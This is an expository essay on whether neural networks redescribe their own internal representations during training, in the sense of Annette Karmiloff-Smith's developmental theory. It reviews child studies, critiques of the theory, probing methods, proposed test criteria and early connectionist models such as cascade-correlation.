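# Do Neural Networks Redescribe Their Own Representations During Training?

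## What is representational redescription, and what in a neural network could undergo it?

Representational redescription is the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith's hypothesis that children, after becoming good at a task, recode what they have learned into forms that the rest of the mind can use, and eventually into forms they can put into words. *Précis of Beyond Modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) describes this as information already in a cognitive system becoming explicit knowledge to that system.

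Karmiloff-Smith illustrates redescription with the example of learning a piano piece, which Brook (1998) retells in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*. A beginner strings notes and phrases together until they can play the piece from start to finish. At that point they can perhaps play it louder or softer, but can change little else. Later they can start in the middle, shift the emphasis or improvise. The notes may be the same, but the pianist now represents them in a different form.

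The same question applies to artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models. Training can continue long after a network gets almost every training example right, and its internal workings keep changing during that time. Nobody seems to have tested Karmiloff-Smith's hypothesis directly on a modern network, so any answer has to draw on experiments run for other reasons. It also depends on how good the original evidence from children was.

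### Blocks, articles and a man with two heads

Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder (1974), in *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, gave 44 Geneva schoolchildren, aged four and a half to nine and a half, a set of blocks to balance across a narrow metal bar. Some blocks had their weight spread evenly and balanced at the middle, some had an obvious extra block glued to one end, and others looked even but had metal hidden inside. The researchers saw 23 of the children again about a year later.

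Thomas and Johnson's *Thinking Developmentally from Constructivism to Neuroconstructivism*, a history of Karmiloff-Smith's ideas, describes how children of different ages tried to balance blocks on a bar. Many of the four- and five-year-olds began by setting a block down anywhere, pressing hard above the point of contact and letting go. The block fell, and they gradually learned that it had properties of its own. They eventually succeeded by moving the block along the bar, releasing and catching it, until it stayed up. The six- and seven-year-olds did worse in some respects. They believed that things balance at their geometric centre, so they kept starting at the middle of blocks that could not balance there. The eight- and nine-year-olds paused to consider the block first, succeeded, and could sometimes explain that a block may be heavier on one side.

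Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder explained the dip by arguing that the same outcome can mean different things to different children. When a lopsided block balances off-centre, it is a success for a child who only wants it to stay up, but a counterexample for a child who believes that blocks balance at their middle. They also warned against reading the ages as fixed stages, because 22 of the children did a second task, building toy railway circuits, and a child who was testing a theory in one task might simply be trying to succeed in the other.

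Psychologists call this pattern a U-shaped curve because performance starts out good, gets worse and then recovers. Children's use of English past tenses follows it too. A child says "thought", later "thinked", and finally "thought" again. Counting correct answers can't distinguish the two high ends of the U, but Karmiloff-Smith claimed that different representations lie behind them. We likewise can't tell from a neural network's test score alone what produced it.

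Changes in children's speech are harder to attribute to physical feedback than changes in how they balance blocks, which fall over when a child gets them wrong. In *From meta-processes to conscious access*, Karmiloff-Smith (1986) studied the small words that French speakers put before nouns, such as *un*, *la* and *mon*, which have to agree with the noun. Children were starting to choose the right word between the ages of four and five. Later they began to stop and correct themselves, and only after that could they explain their choices. One child of eight years and four months said that "the book" was right because there was only one book among the objects.

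She was most interested in the corrections children made to utterances that were already correct and clear. The children also added words that French does not need. *Un mouchoir* can mean "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief", and some children went through a period of saying *un de mouchoir* for "one handkerchief", an example McClelland (2021) cites in *Representational Redescription*, an appreciation of her work. On her account, the child started with two separate procedures that produced the same word, then linked them internally. While the link was new, the child marked the difference aloud as a kind of support. Later the child dropped the extra word and sounded just as before. Outside pressure is a poor explanation of this temporary change, because listeners had understood the earlier speech and nobody had corrected it.

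Levy (1999) disputes part of this in *Early Metalinguistic Competence*. She studied children aged two and three whom an adult had asked "What?" after a mistake, and argues that they already have a monitor that detects errors and enables repair. She presents this as contrary to Karmiloff-Smith's account. The two findings may conflict less than she suggests, because Levy's children were correcting errors after an adult prompted them, while Karmiloff-Smith based her argument on spontaneous repairs to speech that contained no errors.

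The most vivid evidence comes from children's drawings, which have also prompted the most follow-up work. Karmiloff-Smith asked children aged 4–6 and 8–10 to draw a man, a house or an animal, and then one "that does not exist". The younger children changed the size or shape of parts, or left parts out, and kept to their usual drawing order. The older children moved parts around and borrowed from other categories, giving a man a horse's legs or a house wings. To test whether the younger children simply lacked ideas, she asked another eight children of that age to draw a man with two heads. When the first child began drawing a second head, she thought her hypothesis was wrong. But that child and six of the other seven went on to draw two whole bodies with arms and legs, working slowly and often starting over.

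Eight children is a very small sample, and larger studies have weakened the result. Zhi, Thomas and Robinson (1997), in *Constraints on Representational Change*, ran four experiments on the two-headed man with children aged three to nine. They found more flexibility than Karmiloff-Smith had, and evidence that some children had misunderstood the request. But a substantial number of children were inflexible and stayed so over time, and misunderstanding could not explain this. Their inflexibility might come from a wish to keep the picture symmetrical, and the study concluded that the data gave "only qualified support" to the idea of an internal constraint. Spensley and Taylor (1999), in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, asked for a man with a beard, or interrupted the child, and found that young children could change course partway through a drawing.

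Karmiloff-Smith had by then revised her claim that a child cannot break into a drawing routine once it has begun, and she later suggested that children have a series of subroutines rather than one rigid whole. Picard and Vinter (2007), in *Relationships Between Procedural Rigidity and Interrepresentational Change in Children's Drawing Behavior*, tested 240 children aged five to nine on hybrids such as a house with wings or a mushroom that is also a castle. Rigidity fell as the children's inventions improved. They became more willing to break off the routine early, but no better at changing the order in which they drew the parts. So young children's drawing routines are rigid, but the evidence does not show that children are unable to interrupt them.

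### Levels, phases and the claims that go with them

Karmiloff-Smith classified knowledge by how much of the mind can access it. At level I, for implicit, knowledge exists only inside a procedure that runs as a whole, as when a five-year-old balances a block by feel and cannot say how. At level E1, the child has recoded the procedure so that other mental processes can pick out its parts, compare them and link them to parts of other procedures. The child is still unaware of this knowledge and cannot talk about it. The recoded version is easier to use but drops detail that the procedure keeps, such as exactly how to pronounce a word. At level E2/3, knowledge is open to awareness and finally to speech. This level combines two that she had separated in 1986. In the first, knowledge was consciously accessible in its original code, whether spatial, bodily or linguistic. In the second, it was translated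 into a common code that connects them all.

Besides these formats, she described three phases that occur in a cycle. In phase 1, the child relies on information from the outside world and works to match what adults do. Phase 2 begins once the child can do this reliably. The child then attends unconsciously to the internal representations, and new errors can appear because the extra processing is demanding. In phase 3, the child combines the outside information with the internal representations, and performance recovers.

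Representational redescription differs from the idea that practice makes perfect mainly in its claim about timing. Piaget thought that conflict and failure drove development. Karmiloff-Smith agreed that failure helps a child build a procedure, but she argued that a period of stable success sets off the recoding. Each piece of knowledge goes through the cycle separately and at no fixed age, so a child can be in phase 1 for one French word, in phase 2 for another and finished with a third, all in the same week. The old procedure also survives the recoding. She wrote that the original versions "can still be called upon to run", so the mind ends up with several copies of the same knowledge, in more than one format.

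### Doubts about the theory

Karmiloff-Smith offered a framework but never specified a mechanism. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the *Précis* with replies from other researchers, several of whom objected that she had not said clearly what a representation is or how one turns into another. Butler (2007) collects these objections in *Evaluating the Utility and Validity of the Representational Redescription Model*. Karmiloff-Smith answered, with some irritation, that the critics were repeating what she had already said and that she had hoped for solutions from their fields.

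There is no agreed test either. Shultz (1994), in *The challenge of representational redescription*, wrote that a large part of the job was still to produce psychological evidence convincing enough to deserve a model. The best attempt to supply it came from Karen Pine and David Messer, who turned the levels into a scoring scheme for balancing beams:

| What the child balances | What the child can explain | Level in the scheme |
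|---|---|---|
| Even and lopsided beams | Nothing explicit | Implicit |
| Even beams only | Nothing explicit | Abstraction nonverbal |
| Even beams only | The role of weight | Abstraction verbal |
| Even and lopsided beams | The roles of weight and distance | E3 |

Pine and Messer tested children on five successive days and found that they moved through the levels in this order. Littleton and colleagues (1998), in *The development of children's ability to balance objects*, also reported support for the model from two studies, with 132 and 128 children aged three to eight. The children described in the third row can already put a theory into words while they still get lopsided beams wrong, so the scheme corrects Karmiloff-Smith, who had placed speech later.

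However, Butler cites a 2005 experiment by Horst and colleagues that found nearly steady improvement across children aged four, five, six and eight, with no dip. Butler, whom Pine and Messer supervised, replies that the dip should appear when children are ordered by what they can explain, which the experimenters did not record, and that ordering them by age will miss it. This is a fair reading of the theory, but the scheme defines its two middle levels partly by failure on lopsided beams, so children at those levels are bound to show a dip whatever the truth about their representations. An experiment can still test the order in which children pass through the levels.

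The claim about success is also disputed. Spensley (1995), in *Representational Redescription and the Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, used drawing and block-balancing data to reject both behavioural success and stability as the trigger for change, though she kept the link between flexibility and the level of representation. Butler followed individual children on the balance beam and found that a period of stability did matter before an advance, and that a change in what children said could drive the advance without any change in how often they succeeded. Since these two doctoral theses disagree despite using similar tasks, it would be rash to treat "mastery first, then recoding" as settled even for children.

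Grammar is another difficult case, because adults handle the syntax of their native language with great skill but mostly cannot state its rules, even though decades of success should have triggered redescription. Thomas and Johnson list this among the unanswered questions, along with how to tell redescription apart from ordinary learning and growing expertise, if they differ at all. The second question will also matter for machines.

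Karmiloff-Smith eventually gave up the specific model, with its phases and levels, and became more interested in computer models constrained by how the brain works. But she kept the underlying idea, and in late work she suggested that brain imaging might test it and that its basis might be the "global workspace", a proposed brain system through which specialised regions share information widely. The levels are still convenient terms for comparing children with networks, but a network that didn't pass through them one by one would not refute her idea.

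### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a stretch of text in numerical form, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers. The *weights* are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another, and a large language model has billions of them. The *activations* are the values the units take while the network processes an input. The network computes new activations for each input using the same weights.

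Training usually starts from random weights. The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. *Gradient descent* is the procedure that lowers it: a computer works out, for each weight, which small change would reduce the loss, makes all these changes together, and repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers often add *weight decay*, which also pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In its simplest form the update to a weight *w* is

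*w* ← *w* − η(∂*L*/∂*w* + λ*w*),

where *L* is the loss, η sets the size of the step and λ the strength of the decay. Once the network fits its examples almost perfectly, the first term in the brackets is close to zero. The second is not, so there is still something to push the weights around after the task is, to all appearances, done.

The examples that gradient descent uses are the *training data*. Researchers hold back other examples as *test data* to check whether the network has learned a general rule or only memorised. Near-zero error on the training data is the closest equivalent to a child's behavioural mastery. However, a child who has mastered French articles can also use them in new sentences, while a network that has memorised its examples may fail on every new one. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers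 can follow a single network's development at whatever intervals they like, which they can't do with a child.

Most language models are transformers, in which each position in a text has its own list of activations that the layers update in turn. An *attention head* is a component that brings information from one position to another, selecting the source based on its content. For example, a head might bring information from an earlier appearance of the current word. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as whether the text is in French. It often corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a weighted sum of their values that rises when the property is present. A *circuit* is a set of connected components, such as attention heads, that together carry out a task.

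Two tools for finding these things will come up often. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to read out some property. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features from a long list, with only a few active at a time. Researchers use it because single units often respond to several unrelated things.

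### Which of these could be redescribed?

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, which closely resemble level I knowledge because they have an effect only when the network runs. Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark argued in 1993 that networks of this sort stop at the implicit level. A change in the weights is not enough to show redescription, however, because every training step changes them, and counting every change would make redescription mean the same thing as learning.

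Activations are a better place to look for a new format. McClelland points out that a pattern of activation can specify the connection strengths of another network, and so describe the knowledge in those connections. He calls this description more explicit because neural networks constantly turn one pattern of activation into another, so a network can operate on knowledge in that form. Although an individual pattern is gone with the next input, the code it follows lasts as long as the weights that produce it.

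Features are the most natural candidates because they are the pieces of that code. Suppose a network at an early checkpoint encodes whether a number is even in a tangled way that only one downstream component can decode. If the same information lies along a single direction at a later checkpoint, where many components can read it, its format has changed but its content hasn't. That change would at least outwardly resemble a move from level I to E1.

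A circuit that runs only as a whole and serves only one task is like the drawing routine of a child who can't add a second head without drawing a second man. If the circuit were redescribed, other tasks could use its parts, such as a single attention head. On Karmiloff-Smith's account, the old circuit should also still be able to run, which researchers can check by disabling the newer one.

Of the remaining items on the list, loss, gradient descent and weight decay are possible causes of a change of format, while data and checkpoints help researchers to date it. Probes and sparse autoencoders are instruments, and their results can mislead. When researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, two lists of features may differ because the network has recoded something, or only because the two autoencoders divided up the same activations differently.

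## What would count as a network redescribing its own representations?

By the late 1980s, neural networks could imitate some of the ways children learn. McClelland had trained a small network to predict which side of a balance would go down, given weights at different distances from the middle. It went through the same sequence as children, who first judge by the number of weights alone and later take distance into account. McClelland presented this work in Oxford in 1987. He recalls Karmiloff-Smith telling him afterwards that he had dealt with the implicit part of the problem but not with redescription, which mattered more to her.

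Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993) argued in *The Cognizer's Innards* that a network mixes everything it has learned about a subject in one set of weights. This has advantages, but it prevents the network from using one part of its knowledge separately from the rest. In their words, this is "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system". A network's training ends once its answers are right, which is when, in their view, a child's redescription begins.

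Brook lists what they required of any model of redescription. It should start to manipulate its own representations spontaneously, preserve what it learned earlier, and form new representations with a structure that other processes can work on. They examined several of the more inventive network designs of the time and found none that clearly qualified. Recurrent networks, for example, keep a record of earlier inputs while they process the next one, but still reached only level I.

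### Pruning a copy

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's most concrete suggestion used skeletonisation, a technique Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky had published in 1989. After a network is trained, a program works out how relevant each unit is and removes the least relevant ones. The smaller network spreads its knowledge over fewer units, which should make that knowledge easier for other processes to use, but it fits the original training data less well. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith therefore proposed copying the network first and pruning only the copy. The original could keep doing its job, as a child's old procedure does, and the copy could help with new problems in the same subject or give the learner a head start in a related one.

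Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, thought this the most original idea in their paper but doubted that it would be enough. A simple network merges the steps of a procedure, and she wasn't sure that removing units would separate them again. Reusing the copy also seemed difficult to her. A network that has learned that the amount of a substance stays the same when its shape changes might be a good starting point for learning the same about its weight. But the inputs would be different, and the network's units don't carry the labels that people write on diagrams, so the system would need some way to match the new inputs to the old ones. If the new subject were as complicated as the old one, training would also have to restore the units that pruning had removed.

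She suspected that children copy something much smaller than a network. She and a colleague had asked children to pick out dolls to show what family words mean. For "mother", most six-year-olds chose a child and a woman. For "grandmother", many chose a child and a grey-haired woman, with no parent in between, as though they had taken their idea of a mother and made it older. The equivalent in a network is the activity a single word produces. A trained network already responds to a new word much as it does to similar old ones, so it can apply what it has learned about the old words without copying anything.

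Clark and Karmiloff-Smith also considered cluster analysis, which sorts a network's activation patterns into groups, as a source of explicit representations. Abrahamsen urged caution because different clustering methods group the same patterns differently. The network also may not use the groups a researcher finds.

Nobody had built a pruned-copy system when Abrahamsen wrote, though Brook later tried a version of it.

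### Could something else explain the children?

More fundamentally, Abrahamsen objected that children might not need new representations. She imagined a girl called Paloma, who has concepts of a head, arms and legs before she can draw a person. Paloma uses these concepts to put together a drawing routine. With practice the routine becomes automatic, and she can no longer match its parts to her concepts. Later she acquires a process that uses the concept of a leg to find the legs in the routine, so she can draw a man with one missing. Then she acquires another process that rearranges the concepts, so she can draw a person with an arm and a leg swapped. Her drawings change just as Karmiloff-Smith described, but Paloma has only learned to do more with the representations she already had.

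Carassa and Tirassa likewise argued that Karmiloff-Smith's model is about how a system uses its knowledge, not how it represents it. Abrahamsen liked her own version because it was simpler, but she admitted that it conflicted with Karmiloff-Smith's claim that each area develops separately. A process that can find the parts of one routine should also work on others, so children should become more flexible in many areas at about the same time. Abrahamsen replied that the ages in Karmiloff-Smith's own data were suspiciously close. Across several areas, children were at level I at three or four, at E1 at five, and at the later levels at six or seven.

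Both accounts predict the same drawings, so more drawings won't decide between them. A network is more helpful because researchers can inspect its activations. If it has redescribed something, some layer should contain a new code. If Abrahamsen's account fits better, the code will be the same as before and later layers will have come to use it differently. She also suggested a third possibility, that the steps of a procedure are separate from the start, as in a chain of linked networks. Anyone who finds reusable parts in a circuit should therefore check whether they were already reusable at an earlier checkpoint.

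Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, accepted the idea of redescription but disagreed with Clark and Karmiloff-Smith about where it comes from. They thought that humans have language because they can already redescribe, and that some other mammals may share the ability. Dennett suggested that redescription depends on language, at least indirectly. A small child hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and begins to repeat it, near the stove and elsewhere, with little idea of what it means. Eventually the words are familiar enough to call the situation to mind when no stove is around, which gives the child something to think about. In time the child can drop the sounds and keep the labels. Polar bears have skills for dealing with snow that lions lack, but on this view a bear can't think about snow in general, because it can't extract the concept from those skills.

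Dennett offered this as a hunch that experiments could test. If he was right, a network that only sorts pictures could never redescribe anything. The case of a language model is less clear, because it handles words from the first step of its training, but the words it outputs need not label anything inside it. Dennett's more useful point is that a good label must be easy to distinguish from what is already there. Someone searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key can put a check mark on each box they have searched, but a faint smudge wouldn't work, because some boxes will already have smudges. Similarly, a network's new code is only useful to its other components if they can distinguish it from everything else in the activations.

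### Can gradient descent redescribe anything?

Redescription is supposed to start from an existing representation and make a new one out of it. It isn't clear that gradient descent can do this. Shea argues in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that a network can acquire a new representation without any process that works on the content of an old one. He was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had claimed that we acquire concepts only by testing hypotheses, so we must be able to represent a thing before we can learn about it.

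One of Shea's examples is NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to convert written English into speech sounds. Before training, the patterns in its hidden layer (the units between input and output) correlated with various properties of the text, as any patterns would, but didn't represent them. After training, they fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, and later processing used this distinction. The network had codes for strings of letters all along. These codes helped to cause the new representation, but the network didn't define vowels in terms of those strings or infer anything from them.

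Shea doesn't discuss Karmiloff-Smith's theory, but his argument creates a problem for anyone looking for redescription in a network. Suppose a layer receives activations *h* and multiplies them by its weights *W* to give *z* = *Wh*. Gradient descent changes these weights in proportion to

∂*L*/∂*W* = δ*h*ᵀ, where δ = ∂*L*/∂*z*.

The old code *h* is in the update formula, so it affects what the layer learns. But it is there only as a list of numbers, and the update would be the same whether the numbers stood for vowels, colours or nothing. If redescription has to be sensitive to what the old representation means, a gradient update can't be an example of it.

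A weaker requirement, that the new code would not have formed without the old one, would count too many cases as redescription. Shea describes a theory of how babies learn to recognise faces, in which newborns tend to look at face-like patterns within half an hour of birth, giving a second system the input it needs to learn individual faces. The later ability might never develop without the early tendency, but it would be odd to call a child's knowledge of John's face a redescription of that tendency.

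It is better to look for redescription in what the network does when it runs. Late in training, a network might acquire a layer that converts an existing code into one that other components can use more easily. The layer would do this every time the network processes an input, and the old code would remain in the layer before it. On this reading, gradient descent doesn't redescribe anything itself, but it can build the part of the network that does. McClelland stresses that Karmiloff-Smith saw redescription as something the learner does from within. A layer of the network is clearly part of the learner, whereas it is debatable whether a training algorithm is.

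Every layer of a network turns one code into another, even before training, so recoding alone is too weak a test for redescription. An extra layer is interesting only if it appears after the network can already do its task and its new code is useful for something besides that task.

### When is information explicit?

It is also hard to say what makes one code more explicit than another. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh, whose work Brook draws on, holds that information is more explicit for a system the less computation the system needs to extract it. The numeral "42" gives a number more explicitly than "6 × 7" does, though the difference is small for anyone who knows their multiplication tables.

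Perner and Dienes (1999), in *Deconstructing RTK*, say that a system represents a difference in the world explicitly if that difference produces a difference inside the system. Anything else that the representation depends on stays implicit, though it can still affect behaviour. In the special case of combinations, a system might have a code for "green and small" but no separate part for "green" that it could reuse for large green things. They cite a 1995 experiment in which people learned to recognise a category such as red triangles. Those who had paid full attention while learning did just as well when the display showed only shapes and they had to say which could belong to the category. Those who had learned while distracted did rather poorly, as if they knew the combination but not its parts.

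People who study neural networks often use a simpler standard, *linear decodability*. A layer makes a property explicit if the property can be read from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. This is like Kirsh's measure with a fixed limit on computation, and the limit is reasonable because the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums. Suppose two units, *x* and *y*, can each be 0 or 1. A weighted sum can recover the value of either unit, but not whether the two differ. If the network gains a third unit, *z*, that is 1 only when *x* and *y* are both 1, then the weighted sum *x* + *y* − 2*z* equals 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. Whether they differ is now linearly decodable, even though *z* adds no information, since *x* and *y* already determine it.

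But this standard can be too easy to pass. Suppose a layer has four units, one each for small green, large green, small red and large red objects, and only the matching unit is on at any time. The sum of the two green units shows whether the object is green, so a probe can read colour perfectly. Perner and Dienes would still call the colour implicit, because no part of the code stands for green in general. The difference shows up if we train the probe only on small objects. It will learn to use the small green and small red units, which are both off for large objects, so it will do no better than chance on those. If the layer instead had one unit for colour and another for size, a probe trained on small objects would also get the large ones right.

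Brook also reports the psychologist Kim Plunkett's point that a representation can be implicit in one network and explicit to another, so we have to judge whether it is explicit relative to the task and to whatever reads it. For redescription, what matters is whether the representation is explicit to the network's own components, not to a probe.

### Five criteria and how to test them

In *Understanding the U-Shaped Curve*, Briskey, Greidanus Romaneli and colleagues (2017) hoped that computer models would let researchers measure changes in representation separately from changes in behaviour. They suggested looking at the number and specialisation of a growing network's hidden units. Both are easy to measure, but a network can add units or specialise existing ones just because it is still learning the task, so these measures can't distinguish redescription from ordinary learning.

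Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's requirements are stricter. They cover where the new representation comes from, what form it takes, whether the old one survives and whether other processes can use the new one. Karmiloff-Smith's claim that success comes before redescription adds a condition on timing. The tests below are inferences from these requirements, and neither Clark nor Karmiloff-Smith proposed them.

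| Criterion | What has to be true | How to test it in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Recoding follows mastery | Find the checkpoint where training error gets close to zero, and see whether the new code appears after it |
| Source | The network makes the new code from the old one | Disable the old code while the network runs, and see whether the new code disappears. In a second training run, block the old code and see whether the new one still forms |
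| Format | The information is the same but the code is different | Train a new probe at each checkpoint. Both should be accurate on familiar cases, but the later one should also work on combinations it has not seen |
| Retention | The old code still works | Disable the new code, and see whether the network can still do the original task with the old one |
| Access | Other processes can use the new code | Alter the new code, and see whether performance changes on tasks other than the original one |

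A network can reach near-zero training error by memorising, so the test of timing should also record when the network starts to succeed on test data. Psychologists disagree about whether even children have to reach mastery first, so a network that failed only this test would still closely match the rest of the theory.

Source is the hardest of the five to establish. Disabling part of a network can do general damage, and that alone might make the new code disappear. Researchers would need to disable other parts of similar size for comparison. Blocking the old code during training is informative, but the example of newborns and faces shows that it can't establish the source on its own.

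Retention requires the old code to survive in the same network as the new one. A saved checkpoint isn't enough, because it lets the researcher run the old version but doesn't give the later network access to it.

A test of access needs a baseline, because even implicit knowledge transfers to some extent. Dennett points out that a pianist who has trained only their hands will probably still play organ pedals with their feet better than a beginner. A researcher might therefore freeze the network at two checkpoints, train the same small add-on for a new task on each, and see whether the add-on needs fewer examples at the later checkpoint. If so, this would show that the code is available to a new process, while the test in the table shows that existing processes already use it. Neither test involves awareness or speech. A network could pass all five tests and still be unable to report anything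 about itself, which would put it at level E1.

### Drift, reorganisation and redescription

A network's internal code can change a great deal without any redescription. Imagine a linear hidden layer with two units and a task with two equally common classes. The layer codes class A as (1, 0) and class B as (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second activation from the first and predicts A if the result is positive and B if it is negative, so it is always right. Suppose further training then rotates the code anticlockwise by 90 degrees.

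| Class | Old code | Probe's result | Rotated code | Probe's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 0) | −1 |

The probe now answers B every time, so its accuracy falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The network's outputs don't have to change at all, however. If *R* is the rotation and *W* the weights of the next layer, that layer only has to change its weights to *WR*⁻¹, because

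(*WR*⁻¹)(*Rh*) = *Wh*.

A new probe with weights (1, 1) would read the rotated code perfectly. The rotation is representational drift, because the same information is present and just as easy to extract, and the network can't do anything new with it. But anyone relying on the old probe would think the network had forgotten the difference between A and B.

The rotation is harmless because the layer is linear. Many networks set negative activations to zero, which would turn the rotated code for B into (0, 0) and could change the outputs. Even in these networks, swapping two units leaves the outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights are swapped to match. The old probe would then get every answer wrong. A drop in a probe's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much has changed in what the network does. Researchers have to measure how often probes fail like this in practice.

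A probe can also miss a change that matters. Suppose that every A in the training data is round and blue, every B is square and yellow, and the network at first tells them apart by colour. Later it switches to shape. The hidden layer may still code A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), so the old probe and the network are both still right every time. But the network will now classify a round yellow object as A instead of B. This is reorganisation, because one circuit has taken over from another. It doesn't have to involve redescription, since the network may have learned about shape directly from the input, without using what it had learned about colour, and the change may not help with any other task.

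The earlier layer, with a separate unit for each combination of size and colour, can illustrate redescription. Suppose the network already names all four kinds of object correctly, then gains two more units that take their input from the first four. One is on for green objects and the other for small ones. The network still uses the four old units for naming. If we silence them, the new units also go silent, which shows that the new code comes from the old one. A new output that reads the two extra units can learn to sort objects by colour from small objects alone and will then sort the large ones correctly. This network would meet all five criteria.

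A linear probe could read colour from the layer both before and after the change, so a test of linear decodability alone would not detect the change. The new output could also learn to sort by colour without the extra units, by reading the four old ones directly. This most closely matches Abrahamsen's account, in which a new process uses an old representation, but the output would then need training on large objects as well as small ones.

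The example shows what redescription would look like, but it gives no reason to expect it. The network already names everything correctly, so gradient descent has almost no error left to reduce, and weight decay would tend to shrink the connections to any units not needed for the task. Training on a second task that depends on colour could make those units useful.

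## What happened when researchers built networks to redescribe?

Researchers who wanted to model Karmiloff-Smith's theory added parts to an ordinary network, such as extra hidden units or a second network. They didn't score their models against the five criteria, so the verdicts on whether the models meet them are inferences from what the researchers built and measured.

### Learning in stages

McClelland didn't build his balance-scale network to redescribe anything, and Karmiloff-Smith objected that it modelled only implicit knowledge. Its stages also depended heavily on its design. As Brook points out, McClelland connected the inputs for weight and distance to separate hidden units, and the early training problems were mostly ones where only the weights differed. The network would therefore be expected to use weight first, as it did. It met none of the five criteria, because all the changes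 happened while it was still learning the task and no second code appeared alongside the first.

Plunkett replied in 1993 that ordinary networks could do more than Clark and Karmiloff-Smith allowed. He described a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs, which then helped it to learn the plurals of nouns. Clark didn't accept this as redescription, because reusing the representations had not integrated the network's knowledge. But he and Karmiloff-Smith conceded that change might begin before full mastery, because simulations had convinced them that new representations could form in a hidden layer before they affected the output.

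Greco and Cangelosi made a more direct attempt in 1996. They trained a network to name and categorise objects, then froze the weights leading into its hidden layer. They replaced the weights leading out with connections to three new banks of units, which learned by competition. In competitive learning, the unit that responds most strongly to a pattern adjusts its weights to respond more strongly still, without being given the right answers. According to Brook, the new units picked up groupings that were already implicit in the hidden layer.

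This model does well on timing, source and format because the new code came after the original training, depended on the frozen hidden layer and used separate units for separate categories. It does less well on retention because, although the old hidden code survived, Greco and Cangelosi had removed the connections that turned it into answers. They also didn't feed the new units' output to any other process, so they didn't test access.

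### Adding units one at a time

Brook's main models used cascade-correlation, a method that Fahlman and Lebiere published in 1990. The network starts with no hidden units, and ordinary training adjusts the connections from inputs to outputs until the error stops falling. The program then creates a pool of candidate hidden units and trains their incoming weights so that their activations rise and fall with the errors that remain. For each candidate it maximises

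*S* = Σₒ |Σₚ (*V*ₚ − *V̄*)(*E*ₚₒ − *Ē*ₒ)|,

where *V*ₚ is the candidate's activation on training example *p*, *E*ₚₒ is the error at output *o* on that example, and the bars mark averages. The program installs the candidate with the highest *S*, freezes its incoming weights and retrains the connections to the outputs. If the error is still too high, it adds another unit, which receives the original inputs and the activations of all the earlier hidden units.

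Old units therefore survive, and new ones can build on them. Karmiloff-Smith wrote in 1994 that the method seemed to capture the first level of redescription in ways "very close to the intuitions underlying RR". She was less happy that the program adds units automatically, because this implied that mastery was enough to cause redescription, and she had claimed only that it was necessary. A more serious problem is that the program adds a unit when the network has stopped improving but still makes mistakes, and stops once the network gets everything right. Brook treats each plateau as partial mastery, but the children Karmiloff-Smith studied go on changing after they succeed.

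Brook first tried to reproduce a game that Karmiloff-Smith had used to study French articles. A boy doll and a girl doll each had a playroom of toys. The experimenter asked to borrow "the" or "a" toy of some kind, and the child had to work out which doll she was talking to. "The" meant the doll with only one such toy, and "a" meant the doll with several. When they heard "a", three-year-olds were right about 90% of the time, but five-year-olds were right as little as 29% of the time, and performance didn't approach its earlier level until about age eight. Karmiloff-Smith thought the five-year-olds, who were starting to link the two meanings of *un* ("a" and "one"), took it to mean "one".

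The network received the contents of both rooms, the requested toy, the article and its intended meaning as input, and had to choose a doll. It learned the game, usually with three to ten hidden units. When Brook tested it on new arrangements during training, errors on *un* sometimes rose and fell again. The pattern was closest to the children's when the pool of candidates started large and shrank. Even then, the rise was much smaller than the children's, and most networks made more errors on the definite article, which the children found easy.

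The dip may also have had little to do with articles. In a simpler version, the network did not have to match the requested toy to the toys in the rooms. It needed only one hidden unit and went through just two phases. Brook inferred that matching the toys had caused some of the ups and downs in the full version.

Brook used counting to test access. Young children who can count a set often don't realise that the last number they said answers the question "How many?". According to Karmiloff-Smith, they must redescribe the counting routine before they can use its final step separately. Brook showed networks up to five items, one at a time. The networks learned to give a number for each item, to give only the total, or to decide which of two sequences was longer while still counting each one. Brook then trained networks on one task and measured how much further training they needed for another.

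To check whether any transfer was due to tasks looking alike, Brook also trained networks on strings of letters produced by a simple machine with six states. After each letter, the network had to report which state the machine was in. Brook then changed either the letters or the state labels, but kept the machine's structure the same. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training data, and the ranges cover different training settings.

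| First task → second task | Epochs from scratch | Epochs after first task | Hidden units from scratch | Hidden units added after first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting → totals | 369 | 20–164 | 3.5 | 0–2.2 |
| Totals → comparisons | 481 | 682–1,025 | 6.0 | 5.5–11.5 |
| Letter strings → new state labels | 174 | 52 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Letter strings → new letters | 82 | 392 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Learning to count helped networks learn totals, as the theory predicts. It helped most when the counting task had made the network repeat the last number, which nearly gives it the answer to the totals task. Learning totals should then have helped with comparisons, according to the theory, but it made them harder. Brook attributes this to the comparison task including counting each item, which training on totals did little to prepare the network for.

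The letter-string results count more strongly against the model. The network learned new state labels easily because it only had to retrain its output connections. With new letters, it took almost five times as long as a network starting from scratch, although the machine's structure hadn't changed. Brook concluded that transfer in cascade-correlation depends on perceptual similarity. If the network had represented the structure explicitly, it should have been able to use it with other letters. The model therefore does well on retention, and its new units draw on old ones, but it meets the access criterion only for tasks with similar inputs.

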